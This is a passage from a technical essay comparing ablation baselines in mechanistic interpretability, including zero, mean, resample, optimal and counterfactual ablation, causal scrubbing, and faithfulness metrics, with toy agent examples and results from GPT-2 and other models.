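The peak makes sense for a unit that is usually idle, but many components have no idle state. If the fork agent's target is on the right three times out of four, the most common value of g is 6, which stands for "right". Setting g to 6 on every input changes the output by 0.96 nats on average, compared with 0.55 for the mean and 0.48 for the best constant.

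### The constant that does the least damage

The mean and the peak are both guesses, based only on the activations, about which value won't disrupt the later layers. Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses those layers' actual response. They ask how well the model could have performed a task without the component. To answer this, they replace the component with a substitute that contains no information about the input and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Of all such substitutes, they choose the one with the smallest loss, reasoning that any loss above this minimum can't be due to missing information.

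Their reasoning rests on dividing damage into deletion and spoofing, and they distinguish two ways spoofing can happen. The substitute may fit some other input, and then the network responds as though it had received that input. This happens at the fork when resampling puts a "right" activation into a run with the target on the left. Or the substitute may contradict the information about the current input that remains in the untouched components. The later activations can then become incoherent, because training did not prepare the network for the combination.

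The proof that no baseline independent of the input can have a smaller loss gap than the optimal constant a* is short. For each constant a, let G(a) be the average loss over all inputs when the component has the value a. By definition, G(a*) is the smallest value G can take. Now consider any baseline R that is independent of the input, whether it is a fixed number or a random draw. Because of this independence, one can first average the loss over inputs for each value of R, which gives G, and then average over the values:

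Δ = E[G(R)] ≥ G(a*) = Δ_opt

The G for resampling is an average of the G of each value it writes in, so it cannot be lower than the G of the best constant. At the fork, resampling writes in 2 or 6, each with a G of 1.93. The best constant, 4, has a G of 0.60.

The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose substitute depends on the input. Such a substitute can in principle give a smaller gap than any constant, and the gap is zero if the substitute is the component's own activation.

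The proof also doesn't show that the remaining loss comes entirely from deletion. Li and Janson acknowledge that every available constant may convey some false information to the later layers. Suppose a fork agent records the target's side twice, as g and g₂. Only g₂ determines where the agent goes, and a safety check halts it whenever g and g₂ disagree. Without g and the check, the agent would go to the target as usual. But no constant value of g agrees with g₂ on both sides, so every constant halts the agent on at least half of the inputs. The optimal loss gap is large here, and all of it comes from the contradiction between g and g₂. It is safer to treat the optimal gap as an upper limit on the increase in loss from deleting the information.

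The method also works for a single direction, by keeping the rest of the activation and searching only for the best value along that direction. In the earlier noun example, when 70% of the nouns were singular, restoring the mean along the direction (11.5) gave a 27% chance of a plural verb. The optimal value is about 11.8 and gives 33%, which is the intact network's overall rate of plural verbs. Li and Janson also suggest fitting several constants and using whichever works best for each input. If seven constants were enough to reproduce a model's behaviour with weekdays, that would be evidence that the component sorts its inputs into seven classes. This would not be an ablation in the usual sense, since the choice of constant depends on the input.

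### Name completion in GPT-2

Li and Janson compared the baselines on the Mary-and-John task for all 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Small. To find a head's optimal constant, they adjusted only the 64 numbers the head outputs before the output projection, so that the constant couldn't write to parts of the residual stream that the head can't reach. For counterfactual ablation, they took activations from a prompt with different, randomly chosen names.

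| Baseline | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this baseline's gap (median component) | Average loss gap (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |

The proof guarantees that the optimal gap is the smallest among the first four baselines, so the finding is the size of the difference. For the median component, replacing the mean with a better constant removes two thirds of the damage under mean ablation, even though that constant contains no more information about the prompt. By this measure, mean ablation is clearly a better approximation to optimal ablation than zero or resample ablation, but it is not a close one.

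Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the standard because it changes only the names and leaves the rest of the prompt's information intact, which should minimize contradictions. By that standard, optimal ablation ranks the components best. But under counterfactual ablation, a head that passes on names will pass on the wrong ones, which is also spoofing. The averages in the table suggest that this matters for a few components. The optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap for the median component, but the average optimal gap is only about 12% of the average counterfactual gap. A few components must therefore do much more damage with the wrong names than with a well-chosen constant.

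In a second experiment, Li and Janson tested whether optimised constants also help to locate where a model retrieves facts. An established procedure adds random noise to the tokens that name a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and then restores the original activations in a few layers to measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Replacing the noise with an optimised constant separated the important layers from the unimportant ones more sharply. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, whereas the best group of five layers recovered 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

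### Whole circuits and the MIB benchmark

The advantage persists when researchers ablate most of a network at once. Li and Janson searched for circuits that could do the Mary-and-John task with everything outside them ablated. At 1,000 edges (connections between components), circuits found with optimal constants had a loss gap 32% lower than those found with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling.

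Li and Janson also re-examined a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower than the hand-made one, while smaller circuits had gaps 84% to 85% lower under the other baselines. Since the hand-made circuit came from a detailed study of the mechanism, they take this as a sign that the other baselines had made it look worse than it was.

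That is plausible, but a trained constant can also contribute to the circuit's performance. It has no information about the particular prompt, but it can encode facts about the task, such as that the next word should be a name. With one constant for each component, all trained together with the circuit, the combined contribution may be substantial. A small circuit with a low loss gap would then be sufficient only in combination with its constants. The same applies to mean ablation, which also preserves what the prompts have in common, but trained constants can contribute more because optimisation selects whatever values reduce the loss.

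*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, is the most prominent outside test so far. One of its tracks compares ways of finding circuits and scores them by how far the circuits' behaviour departs from the full model's across a range of circuit sizes, with 0 as the best score. Using the same fast search method throughout, Mueller and colleagues found that optimal and mean ablation scored about the same and that counterfactual ablation did better than either. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, the scores were 0.30 for optimal, 0.29 for mean and 0.03 for counterfactual ablation. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the scores were much closer, at 0.16, 0.18 and 0.15. On multiple-choice questions in the Qwen model, optimal ablation clearly beat mean ablation, with 0.11 against 0.21, but counterfactual ablation was again ahead with 0.07.

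This result is disappointing for optimal ablation, but the test wasn't very fair. The benchmark used counterfactual ablation to evaluate every circuit, which favours circuits found in the same way, as Mueller and colleagues point out. To save computation, they also fitted the constants beforehand instead of jointly with the circuit, and they fitted them to the correct answers, whereas Li and Janson's definition uses the intact model's predictions. In a small model that they had trained to contain a known circuit, they could check the selected edges directly. There the mean and optimal constants scored 0.78 and 0.77, and counterfactual ablation scored 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The differences are small, but they suggest that counterfactual ablation's lead depends partly on how circuits are scored.

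Optimal ablation hasn't become standard practice, perhaps because of the compute it requires. Mueller and colleagues found it intractable for larger models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, from May 2026, cites it but uses zero ablation for the main experiments and mean ablation as a check.

### What the optimal constant leaves in place

Li and Janson call optimal ablation the unique answer to their question. The smallest loss gap is unique once we fix the component, the inputs and the measure of loss, but the measure of loss is a choice. Their KL divergence weights outcomes by the intact model's probabilities. If we weight them by the ablated model's probabilities instead, the best constant for the fork agent whose target is on the right three times out of four changes from 4.53 to 5, which is the mean. The agent then goes right 88% of the time instead of 74%. The constant need not be unique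 either, since several constants may have the same effect on the reference inputs and different effects on other inputs.

Low damage is also an unreliable sign of a clean removal. Oskin kept a circuit for a prediction and replaced everything outside it. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero as the baseline, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling. Zero looked best because it also deleted components outside the circuit that had been suppressing the prediction, so the predicted word could score higher than in the intact model. Li and Janson's measure gives some protection against this. It takes the original model as the ideal and penalises any departure from its probabilities, including excessive confidence in the right answer.

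That ideal is a problem when the aim is to remove a goal. Optimal ablation selects the constant that best preserves the original behaviour, so it measures how well the model could do without the component's information. That may not show what the model would do without the goal. This argument is an inference from the definition, not an experimental result.

Suppose an agent is told which of two doors to go to, one red and one blue. An activation t is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the agent goes to the red door with probability sigmoid(4t), which is about 98% when the instruction is red and 2% when it is blue. If 90% of the reference instructions name the red door, the optimal constant is about 0.51, and the ablated agent goes to the red door 89% of the time, whatever the instruction. Setting t to the mean, 0.8, raises that probability to 96%. Both constants remove the information about which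 door was named, but they also give the agent a fixed preference for red. An agent with no goal involving the doors would presumably choose without regard to colour, or stay where it was.

If the instructions had named each door equally often, the optimal constant would have been 0 and the agent would have been indifferent between the doors. So optimal ablation can make the agent behave as one would expect it to without the goal, depending on how balanced the reference inputs are. When the goal never varies, as with the component k that always outputs 2, the optimal constant keeps it.

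If we instead chose the constant to make the agent reach its target as rarely as possible, the search would favour negative values of k and the agent would run away from the target. Avoiding the target is also a goal. To search for a constant that removes the goal, we would first have to specify how an agent without the goal behaves, and neither the activations nor the original model's predictions contain that information.

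## The case for swapping in an activation from another input

A component in a working network rarely outputs the same value on every input, but replacing its output with zero, the mean or the optimal constant fixes it at one value. Resample ablation preserves the usual variation because it replaces the component's activation with one the component produced on another input. The preference for this baseline comes mainly from *Causal scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in December 2022.

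### Testing an explanation with swaps

Redwood wanted a standard test for explanations of how a network does something. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a version of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues define a hypothesis as a graph G of the network's computation, a simpler graph I whose nodes are features a person can understand, and a correspondence c that assigns each node of I to a node of G.

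In their example, a network reads three numbers and predicts a label. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first number is above 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of them is, while the third number and component C play no part. If this is right, two kinds of swap should not hurt the network's performance. On the input (5, 6, 7), one can give A the activation it had on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. One can also give C its activation from any other input, which is resample ablation.

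Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. It starts at the output and works backwards. For each component in the explanation, it picks a random input that agrees with the current one on the feature in question, and then repeats the procedure for whatever feeds into that component. As Geiger and colleagues note, this intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the proposed explanation. The score is the share of loss recovered:

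(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

Here L_model is the intact network's loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is its loss when the correct labels are shuffled among the inputs. The score is 100% if the swaps leave the loss unchanged and 0% if they raise it as much as shuffling the labels does.

Redwood's own explanations did moderately well. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84% of the loss. The full version, which allowed fewer shortcuts and combined activations from up to 51 inputs, recovered 72%. Redwood also tested the usual account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time. That account recovered 35% of the loss, and a version with several extra pathways recovered 86%.

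A low score suggests that the explanation is incomplete, but an explanation can score highly without being correct. For instance, if two features always occur together in the data, the test can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three related tests. In a later comment on *Causal scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, said that it was unclear what the percentages mean, and that the poor scores were part of why Redwood gave up interpretability research. Another commenter replied that explanations of some very small models had held up well.

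### Three arguments against constants

Redwood's preference for swaps doesn't depend on the rest of the method. When a researcher says that a component doesn't matter, the sensible reading is that its activations carry no information relevant to the behaviour, although later layers may still rely on their usual size and spread. The researcher can't mean that later layers ignore the activations altogether, because replacing them with enormous numbers would wreck almost any network. A random swap tests the sensible reading exactly, because it keeps the distribution of activations and breaks only their link with the current input, whereas a constant removes both.

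The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three ways zero and mean ablation can go wrong. One is that zero or the mean may be far from anything the component ever produces, just as the centre of the ring of weekdays is far from every weekday. The ablated network may then do either worse or better than it should.

Replacing activations with a constant can also shift measured performance in either direction. Suppose a network predicts house prices, and one module is irrelevant for the houses in the test set. The network was never trained with this module set to its mean, and setting it there raises every prediction by £10,000. If the predictions were already £10,000 too high, mean ablation doubles the error and the module looks important. If they were £10,000 too low, mean ablation corrects them and the module looks harmful. Swapping in one of the module's ordinary activations would not change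 the predictions in either case.

Third, replacing an activation with a constant removes variation that the network may depend on. The appendix describes a network with three modules, trained with dropout. It normally computes its output from M1 and M2, but if dropout removes M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. For example, suppose the right answer is M1 + M2, where M2 is 3 or −3 equally often, and M3 is 2.9 or −2.9 with the same sign as M2. The last layer outputs M1 + M2 unless M2 is 0, when it outputs M1 + M3. The mean of M2 is 0, so zero and mean ablation both trigger the fallback, and M2 looks irrelevant. Under resample ablation, M2 has the wrong sign half the time, and the output is then off by 6.

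Much of this depends on the mean being zero. If M2 is 2 or 8 instead, and M3 is again within 0.1 of it, the mean is 5 and no longer triggers the fallback:

| Baseline for M2 | Average squared error, M2 is −3 or 3 | Average squared error, M2 is 2 or 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.01 | 9 |
| Resample | 18 | 18 |

In the right-hand column, resample ablation does twice as much damage as mean ablation. This always holds when the later computation is linear and the loss is a squared distance, because an activation's average squared distance is Var(A) from the mean and 2Var(A) from another random draw. The extra Var(A) comes from the noise in the replacement.

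It is also debatable whether zero ablation gives the wrong answer here. Resampling shows that the intact network uses M2. But Li and Janson argue that dropout trains later layers to treat a zero as missing information, so zero ablation of such a network accurately measures the loss of information. By their reasoning, M2 is dispensable and 0.01 is the correct figure. Both sides agree on what the network does, but they disagree about whether "M2 matters" describes how the network works now or how well it could do without M2.

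Gao, Rajaram and colleagues replied to all three arguments in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models in which most weights are zero, searched for small circuits that could do simple Python-completion tasks, and mean-ablated everything else. They argue that leaving the natural distribution matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant parts, and that it should then hurt performance much more often than help. They also argue that unpredictable effects make the results noisier and the circuits look worse on average, so they are unlikely to make an explanation look better than it is. To guard against missing variation, they ablated the circuit itself and confirmed that the model then failed.

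The first two replies seem reasonable when the aim is to avoid overrating a circuit, as it was here. They help less when the aim is to learn what a network does without a component, because damage from an unnatural value is then an error too. The check on the circuit doesn't fully answer the third argument either. In the three-module network, someone might wrongly propose M1 and M3 as the circuit. Mean-ablating M2 would barely affect performance, and ablating M1 and M3 together would destroy it because M1 is needed, so the false circuit would pass both tests. Gao and colleagues say only that their check makes such errors less likely. They also report that early circuits withstood random swaps much less well than mean ablation. Mean ablation may have masked real dependence on the excluded parts, or the swaps may have added harm of their own.

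### The average effect and the effect of the average

Let f(x, y) be the network's output on input x when a component has the value y. Mean ablation computes f(x, E[y]), the output for the average activation. Running the network once for every possible replacement and averaging the outputs gives E[f(x, y)]. The two are equal if f is linear in y, but usually not otherwise.

This difference came up in an online discussion between interpretability researchers. One asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as a way to approximate resampling with less compute. Another answered that a swap takes no more compute than a mean, since each only overwrites some activations, and that the mean has the advantage of not pushing the model towards one particular wrong output. The first researcher then explained that they had meant to compare mean ablation with the average over all replacements,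 E[f(x, y)]. On that view, mean ablation and a single random swap both approximate this average with less compute.

Mean ablation and resample ablation produce different kinds of error. The fork agent's target is on the right three times out of four. With g set to its mean of 5, the agent goes right 88% of the time. With g swapped in from another input, its probability of going right is 98.2% for three quarters of the replacements and 1.8% for the rest, which averages 74%. Swaps therefore give the right answer on average, and although each one is far off, averaging over more of them brings the result closer to 74%. Mean ablation has no such noise, but it gives 88% however many times it is repeated.

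The average effect is 74% and the loss is 0.48 nats, both the same as with the optimal constant. Computing the loss for each swap and then averaging, as Li and Janson do, gives 1.45 nats. The average loss cannot be lower than the loss of the averaged probabilities, because KL divergence is convex in the ablated model's probabilities. Much of the loss from resampling under their measure therefore depends on scoring each swapped run as a separate prediction.

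Averaging the outputs can do better than every constant. The agent described earlier halts whenever g disagrees with g₂, its second record of the target's side. Setting g to any constant makes the agent halt on every input with the target on one of the two sides. If the intact agent is certain to reach the target, the loss on those inputs is infinite. When the outputs are averaged over random swaps, the agent has a one-half probability of reaching the target and a one-half probability of halting on every input, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Li and Janson's proof that the optimal constant does the least damage doesn't cover this case, because it concerns the average loss of individual runs. But E[f(x, y)] is a mixture of many runs, and there may be no single internal state of the network that produces it. Someone who wants an ablated model to study or use, and not just a set of predictions,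 still has to choose a value for each run.

### A natural activation from the wrong input

The main objection to resampling is that a replacement activation can be natural and still carry false information about the current input. The clearest case is Li and Janson's example of a classifier that relies entirely on component A to tell its two inputs apart and is completely certain on both. If the information in A were only deleted, and the model handled the loss sensibly, it would give each of its two labels a probability of 0.5. Swapping in A's activation from the other input also spoofs the model, so it gives the wrong label a probability of 1.

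The gap between the two depends on how confident the classifier is. If it gives the right label a probability of p instead of 1, then hedging costs log 2 minus the entropy of its original prediction, while a swap to the other input costs (2p − 1) log(p / (1 − p)). Random resampling picks the other input half the time, so its average loss is half of that:

| Intact classifier's confidence | Loss from hedging (nats) | Average loss from resampling (nats) |
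|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 2.25 |
| 99.9% | 0.69 | 3.45 |
| 100% | 0.69 | Infinite |

A has to distinguish only two inputs, so hedging between them adds at most 0.69 nats of loss, while the loss from resampling has no upper limit. A component that makes the network very confident about an easy distinction can therefore rank higher by resampling loss than one that carries more information but leaves the network less certain.

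Redwood chose its scale with this in mind. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that L_random is higher than the loss of a calibrated guess, and justifies this by the aim of explaining why the model makes its guesses. Given that aim, a model that is confidently wrong for reasons nobody can explain should score 0%. Swapping A at random does score 0% for the classifier with 99% confidence. A classifier that hedged on every input would score 70%, despite having no information about which input it had received. When a component has lost its link to the input, Redwood wants the network to stay as decisive as usual with its reasons scrambled, whereas Li and Janson want the best guess that the remaining information allows.

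*Every Ablation Is a Dose* shows how large the difference can be in real language models. The researchers gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in one detail, which made one true and the other false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for much of its ability to tell the statements apart. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the opposite statement reduced the models' preference for the correct verdict by 53% to 57%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had one such neuron, the preference fell from 7.78 to 3.67, measured as the gap between the scores for "true" and "false", summed over both statements.

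Those figures measure the effect of inverting the signal rather than removing it. On a dose scale from 1 (the original value) to −1 (the opposite statement's value), the signal is absent only at 0. If the preference changes roughly in proportion to the dose, removing the signal would reduce the preference by only about 27%. Resampling from a random statement substitutes that statement's value, which may preserve, weaken, invert or exaggerate the signal.

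A swapped-in activation can also conflict with what the rest of the network encodes about the input. Li and Janson note that other activations in the same layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that never occurs naturally, even if the replacement value itself does. Taking several activations from the same input reduces the conflict. Causal scrubbing does this for components treated as irrelevant when they feed into the same node of the explanation. If the agent with the safety check receives both g and g₂ from one other input, they always agree and it never halts, but it still acts on false information, going confidently to the side where the target was on the other input.

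### Swapping between matched inputs

Defenders of swaps can reply that the other input can be matched to the original instead of chosen at random. Counterfactual ablation does this, so the replacement activation agrees with most of what the rest of the network represents. Li and Janson say this is the main reason for the method's popularity, and they consider it perhaps the best of the methods that preceded theirs.

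Their results for name completion in GPT-2 suggest that the benefit comes from the matching itself. They also tried replacing each component's output with its average over the counterfactual prompts, which keeps the altered names but loses the match with the individual prompt. The average loss gap was 0.0412, almost the same as for ordinary mean ablation (0.0405) and clearly higher than for matched swaps (0.0296).

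A well-chosen match can even avoid introducing false information. In sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", researchers change the starting year to 1801. Every later year is then a valid ending, so the replacement hardly favours any answer. Names have no such neutral substitute, because any replacement is still a name. Researchers have to find a suitable match for each task, and Li and Janson warn that some tasks, especially broad behaviours, may have none. Drawing matches from existing data doesn't solve the problem. *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three given positions and a surname at three others, and the whole web may contain only one such text.

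Swapping activations between matched prompts also fails to reveal the role of anything the prompts share. In one task from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the model had to continue a line of Python differently depending on whether a variable held a set or a string. The variable name varied between pairs of prompts but was the same within each pair. Swapping activations within a pair therefore left the name in place, and the part of the circuit that copies it appeared to do nothing. Gao and colleagues found that it was much easier to get circuits that scored well under such swaps, but the circuits were less satisfactory on inspection. Similarly, if two mazes differ only in where the target is, an agent that seeks the target has the same goal in both, so swaps between them can reveal how the agent locates the target but not what makes it go there.

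The replacement can also leak the information that the ablation is meant to remove. Suppose we always replace the fork agent's activation with the one from the same fork with the target moved to the other side. Its g is then 6 when the target is on the left and 2 when it is on the right. The agent goes the wrong way 98% of the time, and its loss is 3.86 nats, twice as high as under random resampling. An observer might conclude that the agent had learned to avoid the target. Yet g still determines the target's side perfectly, with the code reversed. Choosing the side at random for each replacement, as ordinary resampling does, makes g independent of the target again.

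Causal scrubbing has its own version of the leak, because the hypothesis determines which inputs count as a match. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives an example in which a network can either guess one bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that it can't compute, or decline to answer for 0 points. A correct guess earns 2 points in easy rounds and 10 in hard ones, while a wrong guess loses 1 point in easy rounds and 20 in hard ones. The network guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points.

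Suppose someone proposes, falsely, that the network outputs the correct bit in hard rounds. To test this, causal scrubbing replaces each hard input with one that has the same output according to the hypothesis. Half of these replacements are easy inputs on which the network happened to guess the original's correct bit. The scrubbed network therefore answers half of the hard rounds, always correctly, and its average rises to about 2.6 points. It still can't compute the hash, and these correct answers come entirely from the choice of replacements.

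### Drawing from what the other activations allow

Conditional resampling is a more general way to avoid contradictions, and it doesn't require constructed pairs. It draws the component's replacement from the distribution of values the component takes when all the other activations are as they are now. Researchers who study which parts of an input matter to a network have used approximations of this. To remove a pixel, for example, they can draw a new value from those that are likely given the surrounding patch of the image. The patch only partly determines the pixel, so the new value fits in but may still differ from the old one.

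Li and Janson explain why conditional resampling works badly for internal components. If the other activations in a layer almost determine a neuron's value, resampling the neuron given those activations mostly returns the value it already had. Suppose the fork agent steers by g alone, and a second activation, g₂, indicates the same side as g 90% of the time but isn't used by any later layer. Drawing g from its distribution given g₂ reproduces the original side in 82% of runs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The average loss is then 0.69 nats instead of the 1.93 from unconditional resampling, although the agent depends on g as much as before. If g₂ always matched g, the ablation would change nothing.

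## The view that each replacement answers a different question

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders argue that the replacement partly determines which task the remaining network has to perform. If so, two baselines can give different scores for the same circuit and both can be right. The arguments for zero, constants and swaps all assume instead that one of them measures a component's removal better than the others do.

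Their example is the Mary-and-John task. To finish "John gave a drink to", a model has to determine that a name comes next and then select Mary over John. If a researcher zeroes everything outside a circuit, the circuit must perform both steps. If the researcher instead replaces those activations with their means over name-completion prompts, the circuit only has to select the name, because the means still carry the information that a name comes next.

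### What the reference distribution takes as given

When Miller and colleagues posted their results online, a commenter replied that a mean over general web text should work just as well as zero in this example. The commenter added that "mean ablation" is underspecified until one names the dataset. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording was imprecise.

The reply is easiest to see by splitting an activation into three parts, where μ_web is the component's mean over web text and μ_task is its mean over name-completion prompts:

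a(x) = μ_web + (μ_task − μ_web) + (a(x) − μ_task)

Suppose a head outputs 112 on one prompt, and averages 110 over name-completion prompts and 100 over web text. The head adds 100 on any text, 10 more that indicate a name should come next, and 2 more that are specific to this prompt.

| Baseline | Value written | The 100 | The 10 | The 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removed | Removed | Removed |
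| Mean over web text | 100 | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Mean over name-completion prompts | 110 | Kept | Kept | Removed |

Like zero, the web-text mean removes the signal that a name is due, but it keeps the 100 that later layers have adjusted to. It is arguably a better choice than zero for someone who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name.

Published studies have averaged over both broad and narrow sets of inputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* took its means over the pretraining data. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* took them over 100 ordinary addition problems, which don't require adding the extra 1, so the mean presumably stood for "add nothing". That may be why mean ablation gave the same result as zero ablation. By contrast, the mean for the Gemma-2-2B head came only from prompts with a repetition, which the head may signal.

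### How far the scores moved

Miller and colleagues studied faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along particular connections
- what value to write in
- which token positions to ablate
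- whether to damage a working run or repair a damaged one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Seven earlier studies had made seven different combinations of these choices.

For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2, the original researchers reported a faithfulness of 87%. They defined faithfulness as the right name's lead over the wrong name in the circuit, divided by the same lead in the full model. The lead is measured in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The researchers replaced whole heads with means, although they described the circuit as a set of connections. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, average faithfulness rose to nearly 150%, meaning that the right name's lead was larger in the circuit than in the full model. Resampling gave lower scores than the mean, and ablating at every token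 position also gave lower scores.

Some of the choices that changed the score seem like minor details of calculation. The original researchers averaged the leads over all prompts before dividing the circuit's average by the full model's. If the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so the score is 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real prompts, dividing first also gave a substantially higher score, and a few individual prompts scored above 10,000%. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the replacement mean, and about four were enough to reproduce the published 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that a mean over a few prompts is still biased towards particular wrong names.

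The largest change was in a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, a language model, that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The researchers who found the circuit had tested it with mean ablation. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation instead, its accuracy fell to 0%, well below the 33% expected from guessing. They had drawn each replacement from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so the rest of the network favored a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues don't think this refutes the original finding, which concerned where the model recalls the fact, because ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both mean and resample ablation.

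These scores can't show which circuit is correct, because nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had produced from a known program. One program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are x. In the compiled network, one connection carries only the position of each character. Zeroing that connection destroys the position information, so a circuit found with zero ablation has to include it. Resampling leaves the information intact, because the third character is in third place in every input. An earlier study had used resampling to search for circuits but had defined the right answer by zero ablation, and its three search methods all seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling and individual connections both to search for the circuit and to define the right answer, all three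 methods found the circuit perfectly.

This is their best evidence, because it shows two different "true" circuits in a network that people understand completely. But it concerns information that is the same in every input, and the sports result has a different cause.

### Removing a circuit or keeping only the circuit

The choice of replacement matters less when researchers remove a small circuit than when they keep the circuit and replace everything else. Oskin ran both tests on the same circuits. Removing them changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zero, 74% with the mean and 75% with resampling. Keeping only the circuits gave the survival rates described earlier, which were far higher with zero than with the other two.

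*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for circuits found by swapping in activations from altered prompts. On a task of completing Python documentation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00 when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with mean activations, but one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Sensitivity seemed to grow with the share of connections they ablated.

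No baseline is consistently the most lenient. Zero ablation preserved the most predictions in Oskin's model, but it was the harshest baseline in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether five Pythia models use different circuits to copy common and rare words. Under resample and mean ablation, circuits found on words of one frequency mostly worked on words of other frequencies too. Under zero ablation, the circuits' accuracy in the three largest models fell to 0.4% or less on every set of words, so the test could not show whether circuits worked across frequencies. The search for circuits had used swaps, which probably missed connections that carry constant information.

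The most systematic recent check, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, covers six tasks, from two-digit addition to science exam questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, the researchers selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance, and a task's circuit was the set of units selected for at least half of its prompts. They estimated importance in two ways, by integrated gradients and by relevance patching. They then measured two things:

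- **Necessity:** how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its circuit than when they ablate random units of the same number and kind, as a share of the original accuracy.
- **Specificity gap:** how many more points of accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating other tasks' circuits.

The main results used zero, and the researchers repeated them with means over altered prompts from the task they were testing.

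| Units and importance estimate | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward layers, gradients | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and feed-forward layers, relevance | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, gradients | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, relevance | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main findings still held. Circuits of heads and layers matter more than random sets but are barely specific to their tasks, while circuits of neurons are much more specific. Necessity changed most for neurons chosen by relevance patching in the two Llama models, falling from 0.49 to 0.36 in one and from 0.48 to 0.39 in the other. The further finding that the same heads and layers recur from prompt to prompt, but few neurons do, doesn't involve zero or mean ablation, because it depends only on which units the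 importance estimates select.

The estimation method made more difference than the baseline. The two methods' circuits of heads and layers for the same task shared only 23% of their combined members, while the gradient method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

If Miller and colleagues are right, mean ablation should have increased specificity, because it preserves general machinery that zero ablation destroys. It did for neurons, by 4 to 7 points. Specificity hardly changed for heads and layers, so different tasks probably share more than a constant background at that level. Ablating shared layers hurts performance even when their average contribution stays in place. But the study only removed circuits and never tested them alone, so its results are the kind least sensitive to the baseline.

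### Damage from any change of the same size

These studies treat the damage from an ablation as the loss of something the component supplied, but some of it may instead come from disturbing the network at a fragile point. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in a family of image classifiers built from Mamba blocks, which scan the image as a sequence, and attention blocks.

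Mean ablation replaces a block's output x with its mean x̄, which is the same as adding Δ = x̄ − x. As a control, Kousar and Zia added ΠΔ, where Π shuffles the entries of Δ in the same way for every image. The shuffled change has the same size and is added at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to anything the block computed.

In the smallest model, tested on 50,000 images, ablating the block that seemed most important reduced accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled changes reduced it by 1.29 points on average. Over all twelve blocks, the average difference between the two was about 0.02 points, while the average loss of accuracy was 0.34 points. Ranking these blocks by ablation damage therefore mostly shows where the network is sensitive to being disturbed.

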